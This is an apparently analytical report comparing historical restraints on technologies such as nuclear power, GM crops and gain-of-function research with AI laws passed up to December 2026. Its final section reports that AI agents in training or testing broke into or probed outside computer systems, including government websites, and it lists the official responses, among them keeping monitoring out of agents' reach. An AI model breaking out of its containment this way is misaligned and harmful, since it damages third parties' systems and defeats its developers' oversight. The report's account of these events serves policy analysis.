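On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against testing, and within weeks of the explosion India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests. Scientists then showed that the fallout had spread far beyond the Pacific. In St. Louis, researchers collected children's baby teeth and measured their levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that the body stores in bone as if it were calcium.

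The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated, though no treaty required them to. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the next month exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both sides, and in August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

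The treaty has lasted more than sixty years, partly because it restricted the signatories so little. The United States carried out about 700 of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing, all of them underground. Neither France nor China signed, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, suggests that test bans probably helped to stop bombs from becoming more powerful, since the most powerful bomb ever tested dates from 1961. But armed forces had less use for enormous bombs once their missiles could hit a target accurately, so bombs might have stopped becoming more powerful even without a ban.

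### Two pauses that scientists asked for

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues warned that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, which join DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

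The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with a rule that riskier experiments needed stricter containment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned that rule into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines still banned a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for powerful toxins.

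The wider public became involved only after that. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976, then let them resume early in 1977 on the advice of a panel of residents. Congress considered several bills but passed none, because biologists lobbied against them and the experiments were causing no known harm. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979 and several times afterwards.

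The guidelines seem to have slowed useful work only a little. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make bacteria produce human insulin had to fly to a British military laboratory, because the rules required the highest level of containment for work with the human gene. Genentech succeeded first, using a gene it had built chemically, which was subject to looser rules. American regulators approved the insulin in 1982.

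Biologists also led the second pause. *Gain-of-function* research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn what a natural strain might do. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year from January 2012. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories in America mishandled anthrax and flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these incidents involved a gain-of-function experiment and nobody fell ill, but they made promises about laboratory safety harder to believe. A group of scientists called for curbs that July, and the American government stepped in that October.

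The White House then paused federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten of them. It did not cover research funded privately or by other governments. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause and officials began reviewing proposals individually. Few voters had heard of this before Covid. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether the Covid virus had come from a laboratory, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

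### Crops that Europe would not approve

After years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted in March 1996 that beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably given people a fatal brain disease. Later that year the first American shipments of genetically modified (GM) soybeans reached Europe. Nobody had shown that the soybeans harmed anyone, but Europeans now had little trust in official assurances about food.

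Environmental groups campaigned against the crops, supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their products, and the European Union approved no new GM crop after October 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including France's and Italy's, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing its origin. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and that year the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the halt. It ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import. A WTO panel later ruled that the EU had caused undue delay.

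Europe's restriction on growing GM crops never really ended. European farmers grow about 100,000 hectares of them, while American farmers grow more than 70 million. A 2015 law lets EU countries ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and 17 of the 28 members at the time used it. Limits on selling GM crops also partly limited their development. The number of field trials registered in the EU fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Crop development continued there and elsewhere, so Europe delayed its own use of GM crops far more than it delayed their development worldwide.

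### Experiments with sunlight

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. University experiments in the upper atmosphere have repeatedly failed to get started, but other research has gone ahead. Computer modelling grew quickly after the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen argued for research in 2006, and Australian scientists have sprayed seawater into the air over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020. Heninger's claim that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research is therefore too strong.

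A British project cancelled a balloon test in 2012, amid protests and a patent dispute, though the balloon would have sprayed only water. A Harvard team hoped to release up to two kilograms of chalk dust. In 2021 it planned a flight over Sweden to test its equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected, and the project's advisory committee recommended a delay. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

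No law had forbidden either flight. The parties to the UN's biodiversity convention had agreed in 2010 to avoid geoengineering, but the agreement was not binding and exempted small experiments. Opponents feared that research would lead to use, or would give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. They also objected that nobody had shown the technology to be safe, which is hard to do without experiments. Mexico announced a legal ban later, in 2023, after a start-up had released balloons there without permission, and Tennessee and Florida have since passed their own. The British government, however, funded a set of small outdoor experiments in 2025.

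### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

The United States restricted nuclear power mostly through safety and environmental rules. The Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports that the number of federal guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Protesters near San Francisco helped to stop a plant at Bodega Bay in the early 1960s, and local campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations, but opponents never won a national ban.

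A federal appeals court added to the requirements in 1971, when it ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Atomic Energy Commission had to examine each reactor's environmental effects for itself. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, by Ted Nordhaus, an advocate of nuclear power, licensing then stopped for two years while the commission rewrote its standards. Nordhaus writes that reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer to build than earlier ones and cost about 25% more.

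Some of the rules addressed real dangers. The Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, cites a 1975 fire that burned through a room full of cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Designers had not taken earthquakes into account before the argument over Bodega Bay, which lies close to the San Andreas fault.

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, had opened in cinemas 12 days earlier, according to the Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions*. People within 50 miles received an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, and Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports no detectable health effects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nevertheless suspended licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to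 half-built plants. Reactors under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

Utilities had other reasons to stop ordering reactors. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and companies had cancelled dozens of planned reactors before the accident. Plants that already had approval continued to open, so American nuclear generation more than doubled between 1979 and 1990, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. But no reactor whose construction began after 1978 supplied power until 2023, when the first of two new reactors started up at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. That expansion took 15 years and cost $35 billion, according to Floodlight's *Nuclear power could solve US electricity needs. But at what cost?*.

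### How rules became costs

Delays and rework added to the expense of extra concrete and steel. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, if two components got in each other's way, someone had to document the clash and send it to an engineer, who evaluated it and approved a new drawing before workers could move either one. The crew meanwhile worked on something else and came back days or weeks later. This happened thousands of times. When the rules changed during construction, workers also had to tear out finished sections. Pielke, in the second part of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, attributes more of the cost rise after Three Mile Island to the NRC's power to demand such changes than to any other regulatory instrument. In May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to set clearer limits on that power.

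Delay alone makes a plant more expensive because the owner pays interest before the plant earns anything. If a utility borrows at 8% and spends evenly throughout construction, interest adds about 23% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 68% if it takes twelve.

Products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. In the standard model, cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the *learning rate*, each time the total number built doubles. If *C* is cost and *x* is the total built so far, *C* is proportional to *x*^(−*b*), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*). Planners often assume a rate of about 6% for reactors of a standard design. At that rate, three doublings would cut the cost by 17%.

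Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, calculated the rate for 107 American plants and got minus 115%, which means that cost rose by a factor of 2.15 with each doubling, or almost tenfold over three doublings. Some designs might have become cheaper while the average rose, so they also looked separately at the four most-built standard designs. Costs rose for all four, and for three the first plant was the cheapest.

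Limiting a technology's use can hold it back by preventing this kind of practice. When orders stop, experienced engineers retire, suppliers stop making certified parts, and nobody tests improvements. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) notes that American companies lacked expertise and equipment when they started building again. Heninger argues that American rules held back reactor research worldwide, pointing out that countries building plants today still use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, follows one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969.

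Lost practice can explain why American reactors stayed expensive after 1979, but not why costs rose in the first place, since they were already climbing while utilities were building quickly. Experience may have helped little when each plant had to meet different rules from the last. It does seem able to lower costs under steadier conditions. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that Chinese construction costs had halved since 2000, and attributed much of the drop to standard designs and domestic suppliers.

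### How much of the cost came from regulation

Nordhaus points out that American costs jumped twice, in the early 1970s and the early 1980s, each time after a major revision of the rules. Others reply that costs were rising before Three Mile Island, and the Cato Institute puts the increase among plants finished before the accident at about 190%. That is a good argument against blaming the accident for the whole increase, but it doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because the rules were multiplying in those years too. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation.

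Management also seems to have mattered, judging by one reactor. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction during the accident and faced the new requirements, yet its owner finished it in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The free-market think tank AIER (2026) partly blames regulators, but it also blames 1960s government subsidies for encouraging too many designs and a rush to larger plants.

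Eash-Gates and colleagues come closest to measuring how much each cause contributed to the cost increase. They found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules create much of the work for engineers and supervisors, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of regulation from other causes. The researchers then studied in detail the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site accounted for about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017.

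The study does not support the Institute for Progress's claim that regulation caused 30% of the whole plant's cost increase. The 30% applies only to the building, which made up 3–4% of plant costs, and it leaves out design changes that engineers made partly for safety. The study period also starts in 1976, after the first jump in costs.

Researchers even disagree about which costs to count. The Breakthrough Institute's history covers 349 reactors in seven countries and finds that costs rose much less in most of them than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. It uses *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night, with no interest to pay. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that this leaves out a real expense and that the data were chosen selectively. The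 South Korean figures also come from the utility and were not independently audited. Regulation, especially rule changes during construction, probably caused a large part of the American increase, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it added to the cost of a whole plant.

### The same reactors in other countries

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares the United States with three European countries. France decided on a huge nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. French protesters had much less success than those elsewhere. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in a referendum just after the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns.

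Fukushima also led Angela Merkel's government in Germany to drop its plan to keep reactors running longer. The country closed its last three reactors in April 2023. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, shutting half of Germany's plants cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion a year. A rich democracy can evidently give up a valuable technology and keep to that decision despite large losses, if enough voters want it to.

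### Forecasts and visible harm

Only the restrictions on recombinant DNA and solar geoengineering were based on forecasts alone. The EU also had no evidence of harm from GM crops, but a scandal over beef had destroyed trust in its food regulators. American officials paused gain-of-function research after accidents with other germs. Governments agreed to stop testing nuclear bombs in the open air only after fallout had killed someone and been found in children's teeth. The US added nuclear power rules for years based on forecasts, then added them much faster after an accident that caused no detectable injuries.

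The two cases based on forecasts involved small groups of researchers who depended on public grants or a university's reputation, and stopping them cost no large industry much money. Where a restriction threatened an established business or a weapons programme, a frightening event usually came first, though it did not have to involve the same technology or even hurt anyone. This fits Birkland's account of focusing events, but six cases are too few to establish a rule.

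The pauses that scientists requested were short. The scientists knew what they were losing by pausing, and they had the expertise to propose safeguards that would let work resume. Restrictions with broad public support, such as those on GM crops and nuclear power, lasted much longer.

### Why regulators err towards refusal

Officials who approve something that goes badly wrong can expect hearings, headlines and perhaps dismissal. They are less likely to be blamed for blocking something useful, because the people who would have benefited rarely find out. In 1974 the US Congress strengthened this incentive for caution in nuclear power. It took regulation away from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also promoted reactors, and gave it to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to get plants built.

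Suppose a technology will bring $10 billion in benefits if it works and do $100 billion of damage if it fails. On average, society gains from approving it if the chance of failure is below about 9%. Now suppose an official gets only a tenth as much credit for each dollar of benefit as blame for each dollar of damage. That official does best by refusing the technology if the chance of failure is above about 1%. The official would therefore turn down technologies with a risk between 1% and 9%, even though society would gain from them on average.

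Such caution may be wise when a disaster would be irreversible, but regulators' incentive to be cautious can change. In the 1980s, American AIDS patients who were dying while they waited for drugs protested outside the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters. The agency set up a faster route to approval in 1992. Those patients knew how delay was harming them and had organised, whereas a household that pays slightly more for electricity has no reason to protest against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2024 Congress tried to correct the NRC's incentives directly by telling it to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

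### Two collections of cases

People who doubt that advanced AI is inevitable have gathered examples of restraint. AI Impacts looks for "resisted technological temptations", cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its case studies cover nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials, in which researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. Heninger concludes that regulation can stall one industry for about 50 years while the rest of society carries on normally. He also thinks innovation rarely moves abroad when a country crushes it, because the cities and institutions that produce it are hard to rebuild elsewhere.

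Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, describes about twenty cases of restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a sample from a longer working list. They include a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed and nobody built, nuclear-powered aircraft, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because abandoned weapons are less well known than those that were built, and historians may wrongly assume that the abandoned ones would never have worked.

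Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because both start from cases where somebody held back. An estimate would need to cover every technology that seemed dangerous, including those that went ahead, such as leaded petrol. Five workers died making the additive at a New Jersey refinery in 1924, and the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925. A government committee cleared the product within a year, and American drivers were still buying it in the 1990s. Counting such cases would lower the estimate, but if forgotten cases of restraint are as common as Maas suspects, counting those would raise it. It is therefore unclear whether the collections overstate or understate how often restraint succeeds.

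Some of the technologies may have failed for ordinary reasons. Maas mentions Project West Ford, in which the US Air Force put half a billion copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals. The air force then lost interest because communications satellites worked better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries and cheap fuel are at least as good an explanation. He accepts that motives are hard to separate and that many projects ended because of cost or infighting.

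It is also unclear how much money anyone gave up, and a technology is easier to forgo when nobody stands to make a fortune from it. AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year by replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of its electricity, assuming it could build reactors as cheaply as South Korea. Replacing natural gas would save almost nothing. Much of the benefit would be cleaner air, which no company can sell. Regulators also let many American utilities recover construction costs from their customers, which Nordhaus says made the utilities less concerned about rising costs.

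Heninger describes the pauses behind his figure of 50 years as mostly global, but China has 58 reactors in operation, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, and has recently approved about ten more each year. The American halt in construction was therefore national, even if reactor research slowed everywhere. Still, the collections disprove the claim that nobody ever turns down a valuable technology. The table below shows how long each restriction lasted, though in several cases the work continued elsewhere.

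| Case | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-air nuclear tests | Visible harm | 1958–61, then from 1963 on | Research, which moved underground |
| Recombinant DNA | Forecast | 7 months, and until 1979 or later for some experiments | Research |
| Gain-of-function, US | Accidents with other germs | 3 years, and again from 2025 | Research with federal funding |
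| GM crops, EU | Forecast, after a beef scandal | Over 5 years for approvals, and still in force for most farms | Use, and indirectly field research |
| Solar geoengineering | Forecast | More than a decade for university flights | Research |
| Nuclear power, US | Forecasts, then an accident | About 45 years without a completed new start | Use, and indirectly research |
| Nuclear power, Italy | Disaster abroad | Since 1990 | Use |
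| Nuclear power, Germany | Disaster abroad | Phase-out from 2011, complete since 2023 | Use |

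## What governments have done about AI so far

Between 2023 and December 2026, governments responded to AI mostly by demanding information. In some places developers must now publish safety plans and report accidents, and some employers will soon have to disclose more when they cut jobs because of software. None of the main laws caps how powerful a model may become. Legislators wrote stricter bills on both jobs and catastrophe, but most were vetoed or lost their strictest parts before taking effect.

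### Reading a law's purpose from its text

The text of a law is a more reliable guide to the concern behind it than politicians' speeches, which give several reasons for the same bill. When Sen. Jerry McNerney's office promoted SB 813, a California bill on AI audits, it listed harm to children, bias, fraud, election tampering, deepfakes and "widespread job displacement" among the dangers of AI. A measure therefore counts here as a response to catastrophic risk if its findings or duties deal with mass casualties, enormous damage or loss of control over AI, and as a response to job loss if they deal with dismissing or replacing workers.

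This rule probably undercounts job protection, because legislators can present it as something else, as New Jersey's did with petrol pumps. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by chatbot. The law's stated purpose is to protect patients, which makes it a consumer law by its text. But the state agency that enforces it said the law would also protect the jobs of mental-health professionals.

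### Catastrophic risk

California came closest to restricting frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would not have capped the size of a model.

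SB 1047 would also have held developers accountable for potential harm, according to The Hill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The same day, the California Governor's Office (2024) announced that the state would bring unions and businesses together to explore the use of generative AI at work.

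Newsom then convened a panel of experts, and the California Governor's Office (2025) said SB 53 responded to their recommendations. The new law kept the old bill's compute threshold and its focus on mass casualties, but dropped the ban on release and the shutdown requirement.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The final version, which is close to California's law, instead requires large developers to publish how they manage risk and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators also considered a frontier safety bill, SB 315.

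In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill included one audit to check whether a system complied with state law and another to assess it against an advanced safety standard. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, the journalist Richard Ramos reported. Both laws could serve almost any purpose, so they only partly count as responses to catastrophic risk.

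The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its examples of systemic risk include loss of control, help with making weapons, and harm to democracy and public health.

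Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, so it can limit deployment if disclosure fails. Such an order would not stop the developer from training the next model elsewhere.

The leading bill in the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill does not limit training.

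President Trump instead chose a voluntary agreement on frontier AI safety, which he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. These promises include more outside checking than SB 53 requires, but no law obliges the companies to keep them.

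### Jobs

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), a bill on workplace AI introduced in December 2024, would have regulated software used in nearly every employment decision, including hiring, promotion and job assignments. It would usually have required employers to warn people before using the software. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025. HR Dive reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even innocuous tools, and to restrictions he considered too broad.

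Its successor, SB 947, covers only discipline and dismissal, and protects employees but not contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on software must have a person corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews, and must give the employee written notice. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) sets the civil penalty at $500 per violation.

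SB 947 deals more with unfair treatment at work than with job loss, and it does little to stop AI from replacing workers. A company that automates its call centre can still dismiss everyone who works there, provided a person makes the decision. The law's only finding about its purpose is that the subject is a statewide concern, so this report classes it under job loss solely because of the duties it imposes.

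SB 951, signed the same day, does concern job loss, and it lost more of its provisions before it was signed. The April 2026 version required employers to give 90 days' notice before technology displaced a specified number of workers, and barred them from discharging those workers during that time (Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, 2026). A later version described by the California Legislature cut the notice to 60 days and gave displaced workers first claim on the employer's other vacancies. The signed law includes neither the protection from discharge nor the claim on vacancies.

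The surviving provision only adds a few lines to a notice that employers already had to send 60 days before a mass layoff. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the employer must give the number and occupations of the workers affected, the tasks it will automate and the type of technology. The state will publish summaries. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) shows that the rule covers workplaces with at least 75 people, and that a mass layoff means laying off at least 50 of them within 30 days.

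Under SB 951, a firm that shrinks by attrition, as many firms using AI do, will not have to send a notice. Legislators seem to have noticed this gap, because the law requires a report by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring. The report may recommend a public notice when an employer permanently stops hiring for an occupation because of AI. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, policymakers lacked reliable data on AI's part in layoffs and hiring freezes. SB 951 is a small adjustment aid measure, and its main effect may be to produce that data.

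New York's experience suggests that employers' reports of AI-related layoffs may be poor data. Since March 2025, the state's layoff form has asked employers whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the job losses. By early 2026, none had said yes. That may have been true, but companies have little to gain from saying they replaced staff with software. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. It would have the same problem because it would still rely on employers to identify the cause.

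Senator Elizabeth Warren and Greg Casar have proposed taxing AI. A tax doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of intervention. It could pay for adjustment aid, and it could also discourage companies from using or building AI, depending on what it taxed and how heavily.

Bills that require human drivers in autonomous trucks are the closest modern equivalents of the old full-crew laws. California's legislature passed AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024, with support from the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers. Both bills would have required a trained person aboard self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. AB 316 openly addressed both safety and jobs by requiring the state to report on public safety and employment in trucking. Governor Newsom vetoed both bills, saying that state regulators already had the powers they needed.

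Professionals have had mixed results. One of the laws Newsom signed on 30 September bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Goldhaber predicted this sort of rule, although courts have their own reasons to want it because they have received many briefs citing cases a chatbot made up. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have restricted replacing mental-health workers with AI.

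The clearest refusal of a technology to save jobs outside the United States comes from India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, who has said since 2017 that he will not allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. In China, courts have sided with workers whose employers dismissed them after automating their tasks, ruling that adopting AI is not by itself a lawful reason to end a contract. These rulings make it more expensive to replace workers but do not restrict the technology.

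| Measure | Purpose by its text | Status in early December 2026 | Kind | Limits development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Catastrophe | Vetoed 2024 | Deployment limit, with conditions on training | Partly |
| SB 53, California | Catastrophe | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophe | Takes effect January 2027 | Disclosure | No |
| AI Act's general-purpose duties, EU | Catastrophe, among others | Enforceable since August 2026 | Disclosure, with power to withdraw a model | No |
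| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Mixed | Signed September 2026 | Audit, voluntary for developers | No |
| White House accord | Frontier safety | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Audit | No |
| FRONTIER Act, US | Catastrophe | In the House, under revision | Disclosure and audit | No |
| SB 7, California | Jobs | Vetoed 2025 | Deployment limit | No |
| SB 947, California | Jobs | Takes effect July 2027 | Deployment limit | No |
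| SB 951, California | Jobs | Takes effect January 2027 | Adjustment aid | No |
| Layoff-form question, New York | Jobs | In use since 2025 | Adjustment aid | No |
| Hawley–Warner layoff reports, US | Jobs | Introduced 2025 | Adjustment aid | No |
| Warren–Casar tax, US | Jobs | Proposed | Depends on design | Depends on design |
| Drivers in autonomous trucks, California | Road safety and jobs | Vetoed 2023 and 2024 | Deployment limit | No |

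Concern about catastrophic risk has led governments to impose stronger duties on AI developers, while concern about job loss has led them to impose duties on employers. This is partly because a law about dismissals naturally applies to employers. As a result, the job-loss concern has so far affected the companies building frontier models mainly through their customers.

### Children, fairness and rivalry with China

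Many AI laws are motivated by neither job loss nor catastrophe, and some of them are stricter than the laws that are. On 10 September 2026, the day after signing SB 813, Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children online. One of them, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside child-safety audits. California made audits optional for models that might help someone make a weapon.

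New York passed a law that bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature in companion chatbots for minors, including outputs that encourage self-harm or suggest the chatbot is human. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on illegally obtained data, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). Legal pressure to protect children also extends beyond chatbots. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its platforms for teenagers in a settlement with 52 attorneys general, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

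The number of AI bills or laws is a misleading measure of concern about either job loss or catastrophe. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A total like that includes subjects as different as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for example, dealt with biased decisions about things like loans and jobs.

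Legislators seem willing to impose bans and compulsory audits to protect children when parents can testify about a child who died. This also weakens the argument that they go easy on frontier models because they dislike regulating technology in general. The industry may resist child protection rules less, since removing a feature from a companion chatbot costs much less than withholding a frontier model.

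Rivalry with China has produced the closest thing to a real limit on AI development. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to train large models. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. A bill before Congress would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Commerce Department had nevertheless approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then.

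China has proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026). Both governments are trying to keep an advantage, and neither government's controls limit what its own companies may build.

### After the break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI agents in training or testing broke into or probed computer systems outside their developers' control, including government websites. These events offer a test of Birkland's theory. The main official responses within three months of the disclosures were these:

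| Date in 2026 | Response | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | California signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary assessments |
| September | Florida seeks to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards | A development limit, if it succeeds |
| September | 20 governments and the EU adopt a call for control of frontier models | None directly |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary promises |
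| Early October | Trump creates a Super Intelligence Force, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days | None yet |
| 9 October | The force calls on companies to disclose incidents immediately | A request |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | They must hand over documents |
| 16 October | Federal agencies publish ten practices for handling incidents | Voluntary |

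*Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) covers the international call, and *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers most of the October measures. The ten practices are sensible and include limiting agents' access to tools and networks and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach, but a developer can ignore them without breaking any rule. The FTC's subpoenas are compulsory, but the agency is looking for violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported that the FTC's wider inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

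States also acted through the courts and by executive order. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and that Texas followed on 23 October. Those claims concern what the company told its customers, so the break-ins may have done little to prompt the lawsuits. Virginia's governor ordered a plan for AI-related cyber threats that expressly covers AI systems building their own successors. The state's AI task force will ask companies for confidential briefings they have given to regulators elsewhere.

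In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Trump called warnings about AI safety a hoax and promised not to hinder the industry. No government made companies stop testing agents that could reach the internet, and only Florida asked for a limit on development. The companies that paused training that autumn chose to do so themselves.

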